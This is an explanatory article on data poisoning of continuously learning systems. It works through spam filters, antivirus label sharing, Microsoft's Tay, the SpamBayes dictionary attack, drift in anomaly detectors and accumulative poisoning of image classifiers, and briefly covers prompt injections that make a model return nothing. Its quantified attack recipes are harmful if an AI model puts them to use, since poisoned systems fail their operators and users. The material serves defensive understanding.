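# Data Poisoning of AI Systems That Keep Learning: How Bad Live Inputs Make Them Unusable

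## Learning after deployment, and what makes such a system unusable

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering data that a machine learning model will learn from, in order to harm what it learns. In the usual case, described by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, an attacker slips bad examples into a training set. A developer then trains a model on that set and puts the damaged model into service once training is over.

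A continuously learning system is a deployed AI system that its operator keeps training on data from its own use. This training changes the system's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The data, called production data, consists of the live inputs, labels, ratings and logs that the system receives. Spam filters, recommendation systems, fraud detectors and some coding assistants work this way, at least in part. Since users supply the data, anyone who can use the system has some influence on what it learns next. An attacker can exploit that influence to degrade the system until nobody can rely on it. An operator can cause the same failure by accident, through a mislabelled log or a broken button.

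### From frozen models to models that adapt as they work

A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at release. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for more learning after release, calls this "train-then-fix" and gives AlphaGo as one example. AlphaGo's makers trained it at length, then held it fixed when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Similarly, a spam filter frozen in January sorts December's mail with the same parameters. A spammer may find a wording that gets past the filter, but the spammer's messages can't change it.

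Scheduled retraining replaces the model with one trained on newer data. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, calls this the de facto industrial standard. Some operators instead wait for a trigger. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, list triggers such as falling performance, a statistical sign that the data have changed, a change upstream in the data pipeline, and a human decision. Either way, the old model stays in use until the new one has been trained and deployed, so a bad batch of spam reports on Monday doesn't affect the model's answers until then.

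Under continuous updating, a model learns from new data with hardly any wait. In the version that Dasari tested, the deployed model takes one small training step on every labelled example as it arrives. Other operators work in short batches. Cursor, which makes a code editor, takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an update to its autocomplete model and collect data for the next one. The ride-hailing firm Lyft deployed a matching algorithm in 2021 that learns from the outcome of each match between driver and rider. Behdin and colleagues credit it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year, and they also quote the team behind it as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

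Test-time adaptation means updating a model on the unlabelled inputs it has to process. Without labels, the update typically relies on how confident the model's predictions are or how much the new inputs differ statistically from the old ones. A mail filter that adapted this way would change its parameters while sorting incoming mail, before any user had reported anything.

These arrangements have no sharp boundaries. Afdideh and colleagues describe a range from retraining on the full corpus, through retraining on a recent window, to learning online, and they note that the more incremental forms of retraining blend into continual learning. A filter retrained every night on the day's spam reports is also a continuously learning system, though a slow one. By contrast, a chatbot that looks up documents or rereads notes on earlier conversations gives different answers because its input changes,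 while its parameters stay the same.

Operators accept the risk of learning from live inputs because frozen models go stale. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when spammers move from pills to parcel-delivery notices. In concept drift, the right answer itself changes, as when people start to regard a newsletter they used to want as junk. Dasari simulated concept drift in 3,933 runs on one synthetic stream and two built from real data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults. When the model stayed frozen between retrains, the choice of retraining policy changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. When the model also updated on every example, none of 54 comparisons showed a practically significant gap between any policy and never retraining.

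That is decent evidence that continuous updating is worthwhile, at least for the simple linear model in the test. But the simulation supplies the true label right after each prediction, while a live system gets whatever label someone gives it. A model that adapts quickly to real drift will adapt just as quickly to false labels.

### The learning loop

The learning loop is the cycle of input, label or reward, selection, update, check and release, after which the updated model receives new inputs. In a spam filter that learns from its users, the loop works roughly like this.

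When a message arrives, a spam filter computes the probability that it is spam and puts it in the inbox or the junk folder. The user may then provide a feedback signal, which is the label, rating, click or reward that determines what the system learns from an input. Pressing "report spam" labels the message as spam. Moving it out of the junk folder labels it as legitimate, and replying to it may count as weaker evidence that it is legitimate. Most messages get no explicit label, so the operator has to decide whether the system should learn anything from the lack of feedback.

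Next the operator selects what to train on. It may drop duplicates or cap the number of reports it accepts from one account. These rules strongly affect the share of the stream, which is the fraction of the data in the loop that an attacker or a fault controls. That share can be much larger than the attacker's share of users. Suppose a service has a million users and one in a thousand reports a message on a given day. A thousand fake accounts that each report one message would then produce half of all the reports.

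Then comes the update. In its basic form the rule is:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss on the latest batch

or, in symbols, θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; B). The loss L measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels in the batch B. Its gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little, so subtracting the gradient moves the model towards agreement with the labels. The step size η sets how strongly one update changes the model.

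Suppose the filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and turns the sum s into a spam probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With the usual loss for such a model, the gradient for the weight of each word in the message is p − y, where y is 1 for a spam label and 0 otherwise. Now an ordinary invoice of ten different words comes in with p = 0.20, and somebody reports it as spam. The gradient is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80. At a step size of 0.1, each of the ten weights rises by 0.08 and the sum by 0.8, so the filter now gives the same invoice a probability of 0.36. At a step size of 0.01, the probability would rise only to 0.21. The scores of all other messages containing any of those ten words rise too, so a single false label affects mail that the person who gave it has never seen. If the report is one message in a batch of 100 and the gradients are averaged, it changes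 the weights by a hundredth as much.

After an update, the operator should check the new model with a release gate, a test the model must pass before it serves users. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to the models that plan a self-driving car's movements, bases the release decision on whether the update beats the checkpoint, or saved version of the parameters, now in service, and on which scenarios the old checkpoint passed but the new one fails. Both questions matter for mail filters too. A new filter could catch more phishing overall and still send every message from one bank to junk, and an average score would hide this failure. A filter that updates on every message leaves no time for such a gate, because each update is already in service when the next message arrives.

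Once released, the new filter sorts the next day's mail, which shapes its next training data. Behdin and colleagues count this among the ways the world changes around a deployed system. At Lyft, for example, each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are available afterwards. When the filter sends an invoice to the junk folder, fewer people will see it and correct the mistake.

### When a system counts as unavailable

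*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts the ability of others "to obtain timely and reliable access" to a system's services. Its definition for generative AI is nearly the same, but refers to "consistent" access to a system's outputs or functionality.

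This includes blocked or delayed access, as in an outage. The taxonomy lists energy-latency attacks, for example, in which someone with ordinary query access drives up the time and energy a model needs. It also lists poisoning under the same heading. Vassilev and colleagues describe availability poisoning as indiscriminately degrading the model on all samples, which effectively prevents its use. A service can therefore count as unavailable even if its servers are up and it answers in milliseconds, because the answers are no good.

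The definition asks for reliable as well as timely access, so a bad filter can fail it even when people can still reach it. A user who has to check every decision by hand has, in practice, lost the service. It is harder to decide how bad a system must be to count as unusable. The definition sets no accuracy figure, and probably no single figure would work, because the answer depends on what users would have without the system. Four states seem to cover the possibilities.

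The system's accuracy may fall so low that the system is no longer worth using, even if it is still right most of the time. If 80 of every 100 messages are legitimate, a filter that delivers everything is right 80 times, so a filter with 75% accuracy does worse than no filter.

The system may refuse, block or flag everything. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that pushes spam filters in this direction by padding spam with words from legitimate mail, which raises the rate of false alarms. Chatbots and content moderation models can fail in the same direction by rejecting harmless requests. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this failure. If 95% of a website's traffic is malicious, a detector that blocks all traffic is 95% accurate but lets in no customers.

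The system may produce no valid output, or produce it too late. If the step size is too large, the parameters of some models grow with each update until the arithmetic overflows and the program returns no usable number. A text generator may learn to end its answer immediately and return an empty reply, or never learn to end it and run until something cuts it off. A fraud check that has to clear a card payment within a second is useless if it takes ten seconds.

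The operator may also withdraw the system. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users, and Vassilev and colleagues give the episode as the first example of real-world poisoning. Tay could still answer promptly, but Microsoft was not willing to stand behind its answers. Rollback is a milder form of withdrawal that returns service to an earlier checkpoint and loses whatever the model has learned since. It works only if the operator has a checkpoint from before the damage and knows which one that is.

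### Attacks that look similar

An integrity attack makes a model err in chosen cases while it works normally elsewhere. A spammer mounts an integrity attack by training a filter to pass one sender's mail, and an availability attack by training it to junk everybody's mail. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between untargeted attacks, which lower performance overall, and targeted attacks and backdoors (hidden triggers that set off a particular wrong output), which affect specific behaviour. According to Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning usually shows in ordinary performance metrics because the drop is large, whereas an integrity attacker has a strong incentive to keep those metrics normal.

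The line between availability and integrity attacks is not always clear. The same taxonomy classifies an attack on the detectors that guard industrial control systems as availability poisoning. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, and an attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors during that time can cause the detector to miss the real attack later. If the detector otherwise behaves as before, this looks more like an integrity attack. It becomes a loss of availability when the detector misses so much that it is practically useless.

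Someone can also fool a model without changing it. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, for example by misspelling the words that give spam away. Zhao and colleagues separate evasion from poisoning by timing, since evasion happens when the model is in use and poisoning happens in training. In a learning loop, the model is trained while it is in use, so the two can overlap. A disguised message that reaches the inbox and goes unreported may enter the next training batch as an example of legitimate mail, which turns the evasion into poisoning whether or not the sender planned it.

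Finally, prompt injection works through instructions. A language model receives data and instructions as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page or email that the model will process. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that cause availability breakdowns by telling the model to do a long task before answering, not to use a search tool, or to return nothing. The result is hard for users to tell from a poisoned model, but the parameters have not changed, and the trouble stops once the hidden text is out of the model's input. Deleting a poisoned message after the model has trained on it does not undo its influence, which stays in the parameters until further training or a rollback removes it. An injected conversation has the same lasting influence if the operator later trains on the log.

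All of these definitions assume an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. Their glossary entry for availability breakdown omits the word "deliberate", but their statement of scope excludes such failures. This boundary is sensible for a catalogue of attacks but too narrow for explaining how live data ruins a system that learns, because the update rule doesn't depend on intent. Suppose a redesign of the mail app puts "report spam" where "archive" used to be. Thousands of honest users would label their own invoices as spam, and each report would change the weights exactly as much as a malicious one. Corrupted data, meaning data that does the same harm by accident, therefore belongs alongside poisoning. An operator may not know at first which of the two damaged the filter.

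## How live inputs get their labels and rewards

A hostile message does no lasting harm to a mail filter that never trains on it. To do lasting damage, an attacker has to get the message into training together with a feedback signal. The attacker can therefore try to manipulate the content, the signal, or both, and these often come from different people. With email, the sender writes the message and the recipient decides whether to report it.

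Labels and rewards usually come from users' reports, another organisation's verdict, or behaviour such as clicks. Some systems also train on labels that the model itself produced. Outsiders can influence all of these, though some are harder to influence than others.

### Reports from users

Anyone with an email account can label the messages it receives as spam or not spam. If a single filter learns from every user's reports, a spammer can open a few hundred accounts, send his own spam to them and mark it "not spam".

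An attacker's main cost is accounts. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's work against abuse, describes very active black-market forums where sellers routinely offer accounts and IP addresses. Bursztein attributes much of this trade to rate limits, which cap what one account or address may do. Attackers who reach the cap need more accounts, which they can buy on the forums.

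According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say how many reports or accounts were involved or whether any attempt skewed the filter. Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one classifier would not by itself decide what reaches the inbox.

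These spammers wanted Gmail to let more spam in. They had no reason to ruin Gmail, since they needed people to keep reading email there. The filter would become unavailable, in the sense used here, only if so much spam got through that users stopped relying on it.

People can also use reports against legitimate content. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and says people do it to hurt competitors or take revenge. In 2017 a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein doesn't say whether a trained model produced those rankings. If one did, ratings from people who used real accounts and spent no money would have taught it that a working app was bad.

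### Labels borrowed from other organisations

An organisation that can't examine every input may adopt someone else's label. Antivirus firms do this on a large scale. Reuters reported in 2015 that, as the number of harmful programs soared, the firms began to license each other's detection engines, swap samples, and send suspicious files to VirusTotal, a Google service that collects information on such files and shares it with security companies. Anyone can submit a file, so an outsider controls its content and may be able to influence the label indirectly.

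Two antivirus companies tested how labels spread between vendors. In 2010 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment in which it had created harmless files and told VirusTotal that it regarded them as malicious. Reuters reported that within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging all ten files, though Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts the number of files at 20. Boris Sharov, chief executive of its competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his firm ran a similar test by sending slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and explaining that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did. A firm that counts how many others have flagged a file would have seen this as growing confirmation, but Sharov thought the firms were simply following each other.

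*Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), published on 14 August 2015, reported a much more serious claim. Two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab said that the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into classifying clean files as malicious, off and on for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. By their account, engineers took an important program found on many PCs, added bad code to it, and sent the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival products flagged the altered file and, if it looked enough like the original, the original too, so customers' computers deleted or disabled a file they needed. This took more skill than buying accounts. The former employees said that researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out what would fool a rival's software.

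Kaspersky Lab denied all the accusations, calling them "meritless and simply false". It said it had been a victim itself in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and several firms, including Kaspersky, began flagging good ones. Two weeks after the first story, Reuters quoted emails from 2009, attributed to co-founder Eugene Kaspersky, in which he expressed a wish to hit the company's rival AVG with false alarms. The emails don't confirm that an attack took place, and the company questioned whether they were genuine.

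Someone did plant such files. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's director of antimalware research, told Reuters that many customers called in March 2013 because Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. It took him about six hours to find that someone had put bad code into a copy of the legitimate file. Microsoft had classified the copy as malicious, and its program quarantined the real file because the two were so similar. Over the following months his team found hundreds, and eventually thousands, of good files altered in the same way. AVG's former chief technology officer described about four waves of bad samples a year for about four years, ending in early 2013.

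Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer case. Sharov, a competitor with little reason to protect the company, also doubted that it had deliberately attacked anyone. The damage is hard to measure, because antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons and firms catch many incidents when only a few customers have noticed. The products in these accounts flagged files that resembled known bad ones, and it isn't clear how many used a trained model. But each new sample changed what the product would block next, and a learning loop goes wrong in the same way.

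A later case shows that a borrowed label may depend very little on the file. In 2020 researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, according to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE. Somebody had run an original sample through a code-rewriting tool and submitted many variants to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. Some variants received the family's name even though they could not run.

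### Clicks, acceptances and conversations

Operators have a lot of behavioural data because, unlike reports and verdicts, it doesn't require anyone to make a judgement. A recommender learns from clicks, and a code editor learns from the suggestions that programmers accept. A chatbot's operator may collect ratings of its answers and signs of whether people carried on talking. The operator decides in advance what each action will count as, so a click counts as interest even if it was accidental.

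An outsider can produce the same actions by hand or with a script, and this may cost almost nothing where the service doesn't require an account. When counts are small, a few fake actions can change a rate a lot. Suppose a shop's recommender shows a kettle 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, a rate of 2%. Fifty scripted visits that all end in a click raise the rate to 70 in 1,050, or 6.7%, so the recommender shows the kettle more often and other goods less often. If enough sellers do this, the recommendations mostly reflect who bought the most clicks, and shoppers have no reason to look at them.

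Attackers can also exploit a system that treats suspicious behaviour as evidence of cheating. Bursztein has seen many attackers put fake likes on other people's legitimate content, either to cover their own tracks or to get the innocent owner penalised. If a model learned to demote anything with a sudden burst of likes, an attacker could get any content they chose demoted by sending it fake likes.

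A chatbot that trains on its conversations uses people's words both as input and as examples of how people talk. The best-known case is Microsoft's Tay, though it is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016, as a bot that would talk like a young American. Fortune (2016) quotes the company's pitch that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours Tay was posting praise of Hitler and conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

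Many of those tweets may have involved no learning at all. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and trolled it more or less at random, which in his view did not poison it. At about 16:50 someone stumbled on a command, "repeat after me", that made Tay post whatever text followed, and five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas first wrote that the repeated text had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in other conversations, but he withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text once, and the trolls spread screenshots.

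flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, by Davi Ottenheimer, who had drawn attention to the command, goes further and holds that the abuse "had nothing to do with learning". This is probably too strong. Thomas found one offensive reply that didn't follow the command, in which Tay linked the comedian Ricky Gervais's atheism to Hitler. He thought it looked like an ordinary clumsy sentence generated from a large body of text, which would mean that the trolls hadn't taught it. But he had no access to Tay's code and said that he might be wrong.

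Microsoft's statements don't settle whether Tay learned its inappropriate replies or only repeated what users told it to say. In one, reported by Snopes (2016), Microsoft attributed the replies to the bot's learning. In another, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds more like repetition. The ATLAS entry on PromptRiskDB describes the episode as real poisoning, in which users skewed Tay's data through the "repeat after me" function. None of these accounts gives a clear example of Tay picking up a phrase from one user and later using it, unprompted, with another, which would be good evidence of learning.

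Either way, Microsoft lost the service, though deleting the command would have stopped only the repetition. A bot can embarrass its owner without learning anything. In 2015, according to Fortune, a Coca-Cola bot that reposted fans' messages tweeted passages from *Mein Kampf* after the media company Gawker sent them to it.

A smaller case in Thomas's post looks more like learning. A developer on Hacker News described a chatbot that turned racist a day or two after it went live. Judging by the logs, one particularly abusive user was responsible. The developer left the bot running, and after a few months of other conversations it was much less racist, though it still relapsed from time to time. Nobody has verified the anecdote, but if it is accurate, one user supplied enough of the bot's input to spoil it.

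### Correct labels on hostile content

Checking the labels would stop some of these attacks but not others. A careful reviewer would throw out the false "not spam" reports at Gmail, but would have agreed that the doctored antivirus files were bad, because they did contain bad code.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that uses only correctly labelled mail. The target is SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes that an organisation trains the filter on all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose the headers. The attacker's messages always enter training as spam, which is accurate because they are unsolicited junk.

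An attacker can easily get the messages into training. If the organisation trains on all incoming mail, they go in automatically. If somebody labels mail by hand, that person will correctly mark them as spam. Even if the organisation trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

SpamBayes learns by counting words. For each word it computes a score:

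score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing the word + share of legitimate mail containing the word)

A score near 0 means the word occurs almost only in legitimate mail, and a score near 1 means it occurs almost only in spam. The attacker fills each message with ordinary words, in the simplest case an entire English dictionary. Once the filter trains on these messages as spam, each of those words has a higher spam count.

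Take an invented training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, to which an attacker adds 101 messages that each contain all three of the words below. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of seldom-seen words towards a preset value, which would change these figures only slightly.)

| Word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam with the word, before | Spam with the word, after | Score before | Score after |
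|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 200 | 20 | 121 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| invoice | 100 | 10 | 111 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| quorum | 10 | 1 | 102 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Before the attack, all three words were equally good signs of legitimate mail. For "quorum", the score after the attack is (102/5,101) / (102/5,101 + 10/5,000), or 0.91, so the filter now treats it as a strong sign of spam. The attack adds the same 101 messages to every word's spam count, which changes the scores of rare words the most. Each of these words is rare, but most real emails contain a few of them.

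SpamBayes judges a message by up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. In the example, "invoice" no longer counts, "meeting" has become weak evidence, and "quorum" counts against the message. The filter combines the word scores into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

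Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built largely on real mail from the energy company Enron. Their main experiment started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. They compared a 98,568-word English dictionary with the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They also simulated an optimal attack containing every word the victim's mail might use.

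With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary version did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use. The optimal version quickly made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam. The 36% includes legitimate messages marked "unsure" as well as those marked spam, because Nelson and colleagues consider the first error nearly as bad as the second. They are probably right in practice, because a user who has to search two folders for missing mail will turn the filter off and then see all the spam as well.

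The attack took about a hundred emails, but they were extremely long. At 204 messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so it supplied about 86% of the words. A cap on the number of messages per sender would have had little effect on this attack, but a limit on message length would have badly weakened it. Nelson and colleagues say that attackers could adjust to such checks, but they didn't test this.

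The experiment also used stored mail and a single filter that worked only by counting words. Other filters, such as SpamAssassin, use the same kind of learning as one component among several, and Gmail mixes several methods. The result therefore shows how little poisoned mail a simple learner can tolerate, but not how a large modern service would fare.

A second version of the attack needs much less text because it targets one expected message. A company that wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a buyer can send the buyer spam containing the names of the competitor's products and staff. When the attackers guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With half the words guessed and 100 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. Nelson and colleagues count this as an availability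 attack because good mail goes missing. In the terms used here it is closer to an integrity attack, since the rest of the mail arrives as usual. It is also harder to stop. Testing each message's effect before training on it caught the dictionary mail but not this kind. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still cites this difficulty.

This kind of attack is a little older than the SpamBayes paper. Nelson and colleagues credit Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok with a 2006 attack on Autograph, a system that writes blocking rules for internet worms from patterns in the traffic of suspicious machines. The attacker makes a machine behave badly enough for Autograph to mark it as suspicious, then uses it to send traffic that closely resembles normal traffic. Autograph then writes rules that block legitimate users. In the same year, James Newsome, Brad Karp and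 Dawn Song described a related attack on Polygraph, which looks for worms that change their form. The attacker adds harmless features to real worm samples so that the detector learns to block any traffic with those features. The three researchers didn't try this attack against a working system.

Attacks of this sort are usually called clean-label poisoning. The attacker supplies examples but has no control over their labels. Vassilev and colleagues list it under both availability and integrity violations. A reviewer who checked all 101 messages sent to SpamBayes would have found every label correct. The damage came from the words the attacker had chosen to put in them.

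## How poisoned data moves the model

Poisoned data harms a continuously learning system through the updates it causes. A single update usually changes the model very little, so an attacker who wants to make the system unusable needs a larger effect. Many small changes can add up in one direction (drift). They can also bring the model to a state where one more small change ruins it (sudden collapse). New training can also overwrite what the model learned before (forgetting).

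### Drift

Drift is easiest to calculate for an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal inputs look like and flags the rest. Suppose one checks only the length of each request to a web server. It keeps a running average of the lengths, called the centre, and accepts any request whose length is within r characters of the centre. If the centre is 500 characters and r is 100, it accepts lengths from 400 to 600. It adds the length of each accepted request to the average so that it can adapt as the website changes.

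An attacker who wants to move the centre upwards gains nothing from a request of 700 characters, because the detector flags it and doesn't learn from it. The most effective request is the longest one the detector still accepts, which has a length of 600. The centre then moves according to

new centre = old centre + step size × (request length − old centre)

which is the update rule from the first section, with half the squared distance as the loss. At a fixed step size of 0.01, the centre moves from 500 to 501. The longest acceptable request is now 601 characters, which moves the centre to 502. Each poisoned request moves the centre by 0.01 × r, or one character. After 100 of them the centre is at 600, and an ordinary request of 500 characters is on the edge of what the detector accepts. After 300 the centre is at 800, and the detector flags everybody except the attacker.

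The attack takes much longer if all history counts equally. With 1,000 requests already in the average, the next one has a weight of 1/1,001, the one after that 1/1,002, and so on. After i poisoned requests the centre has moved by

r × (1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/(1,000 + i)) ≈ r × ln(1 + i/1,000)

The centre moves by r when the logarithm reaches 1, which requires i to be 1,000 × (e − 1), or about 1,700. Moving it by 3r requires i to be 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,000.

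| Shift of the centre | Poisoned requests, all history counts equally | Poisoned requests, step size fixed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5r | about 650 | 50 |
| r | about 1,700 | 100 |
| 2r | about 6,400 | 200 |
| 3r | about 19,000 | 300 |

The detector that remembers everything is harder to move, but for the same reason it adapts slowly when the website really changes. An operator who wants quick adaptation has to accept results like those in the right-hand column.

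These figures depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker knows the centre and r exactly, r never changes, the detector trains on everything it accepts, and nobody else sends requests. The last assumption matters most, because ordinary requests pull the centre back.

Suppose the attacker controls a share v of the stream, and the remaining requests are all 500 characters long. Let d be the distance the centre has moved so far. A poisoned request moves the centre forward by step size × r. An ordinary request moves it back by step size × d, since it lies a distance d behind the centre. The average change per request is therefore

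step size × [v × r − (1 − v) × d]

The centre stops moving on average when the two terms cancel, at d = r × v/(1 − v). An attacker who controls 20% of the stream can move the centre by a quarter of r, to 525. Controlling a third of the stream moves it by half of r, and controlling half moves it by r. The step size affects how fast the centre approaches this limit but not the limit itself. At a step size of 0.01, an attacker with 20% of the stream moves the centre halfway to the limit after about 86 requests.

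When poisoned requests make up more than half of the stream, the centre doesn't settle. At 60%, it passes 600 characters after about 275 requests on average. The detector then flags ordinary requests and no longer trains on them, so nothing pulls the centre back. The centre keeps moving by about 0.6 characters per request for as long as the attack lasts, and regular visitors can't get in.

In this simple model, the attacker has to outnumber everyone else to lock them out. But real requests vary in length, so some users would be locked out sooner. If ordinary lengths run from 410 to 590, a centre at 525 excludes the shortest requests. The detector doesn't train on the requests it excludes, so the centre moves a little further than the formula predicts.

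Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved corresponding bounds for detectors that measure many properties of each input and treat it as a point in a space with many dimensions. If a detector starts with n points and keeps all of them, i poisoned points can move the centre by at most r × ln(1 + i/n). Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found in 2006 that the effort needed to attack such a detector grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move. If a detector remembers a fixed number n of points, the optimal attack moves the centre by r × i/n, and a step size of 0.01 corresponds to n = 100. Kloft and Laskov found that when the attacker controls a share v of the inputs, the average shift approaches r × v/(1 − v), as above.

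A detector with a fixed memory has to discard a point whenever it adds one. Discarding the oldest point or a random one leads to essentially the same result as the formula. Discarding the point closest to the new one keeps the memory varied, but when Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on such a detector, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points. In spaces with many dimensions, it moved faster than under the simple rule.

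They also dropped the assumption that the detector accepts all ordinary traffic. Instead, they assumed an operator who watches the rate of false alarms. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe version and stops learning for a while. The average shift is then at most

r × [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

With v at 20% and α at 0.5%, the bound is 0.256r instead of 0.25r, so the few ordinary requests that the detector rejects hardly help the attacker. In the proof, an attack fails if it triggers the limit. But an attacker who only wants to stop the detector from adapting may see triggering the limit as a success, since the operator has then switched off learning.

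Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit (requests that take advantage of a software flaw). The centre would have to move between 0.06r and 0.18r before the detector accepted an exploit, depending on the kind. By the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and about 15% of the traffic to do this. Kloft and Laskov then simulated the attack for one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%, so the formula seems to be accurate, at least for this simple type of detector.

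This was an integrity attack, since the attacker only wanted to get one malicious request accepted. Getting the model to reject ordinary requests at the old centre takes a shift of r, roughly 6 to 17 times as far. An attacker who can supply half of a busy server's traffic may be able to overload the server without poisoning the model. Drift is a more plausible way to ruin a small service, or a model that learns separately for each customer, because half of the stream may be only a few dozen inputs.

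The order of the data matters too. At a fixed step size of 0.01, a single poisoned request loses about 63% of its effect after 100 ordinary requests and more than 99% after 500. An attacker therefore has to keep sending poisoned requests or send them shortly before the damage matters. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features much as the spam filter in the first section does. The attacker may change a fixed number of examples anywhere in the stream and looks for the best positions. One strategy changes a consecutive run of examples. Another changes a group at the start and then more at regular intervals, to keep the model from recovering.

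On four data sets, attackers who took the order of the data into account did significantly more damage than those who ignored it. Models whose step size shrank rapidly were more vulnerable. This seems to contradict Kloft and Laskov, whose detector was safest when each new point counted for less than the one before. The results probably differ because the attacks begin at different times. Kloft and Laskov's attacker arrives after the detector has learned from n clean points, and a small step size protects what it has learned. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can change the earliest examples, and a model that soon stops learning can't undo their effect later.

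Wang and Chaudhuri also compared attacks that aim to corrupt only the final model with attacks that aim to keep the model wrong throughout the stream. The attacks on the final model worked better. But the attacks throughout the stream are the ones that affect availability, because people use a continuously learning system while it learns.

### Sudden collapse

Drift takes time, so an operator who tracks accuracy may notice it and step in. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to do the damage in a single update, before anyone could react. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Before any attack, the model received 20,000 ordinary updates, each on a batch of 100 images.

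In one experiment, the attackers altered a single batch to do as much immediate damage as possible, and accuracy fell from 83.38% to 72.07%. In the other, they used 1,000 updates to prepare the model. Its accuracy stayed within a normal range during the preparation and was 82.09% at the end. The next update used an ordinary batch of unaltered images, and accuracy fell to 27.66%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

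The reason lies in a product of two gradients. Let g_test be the gradient of the loss on a set of test images, and g_batch the gradient of the loss on the next training batch. If the step size η is small, one update changes the loss on the test images as follows:

loss after the update ≈ loss before the update − η × (g_test · g_batch)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. The sum is normally positive, which means the loss falls, because whatever improves the model on one set of cat photos tends to improve it on another. If the sum is negative, training on the batch makes the model worse on the test images.

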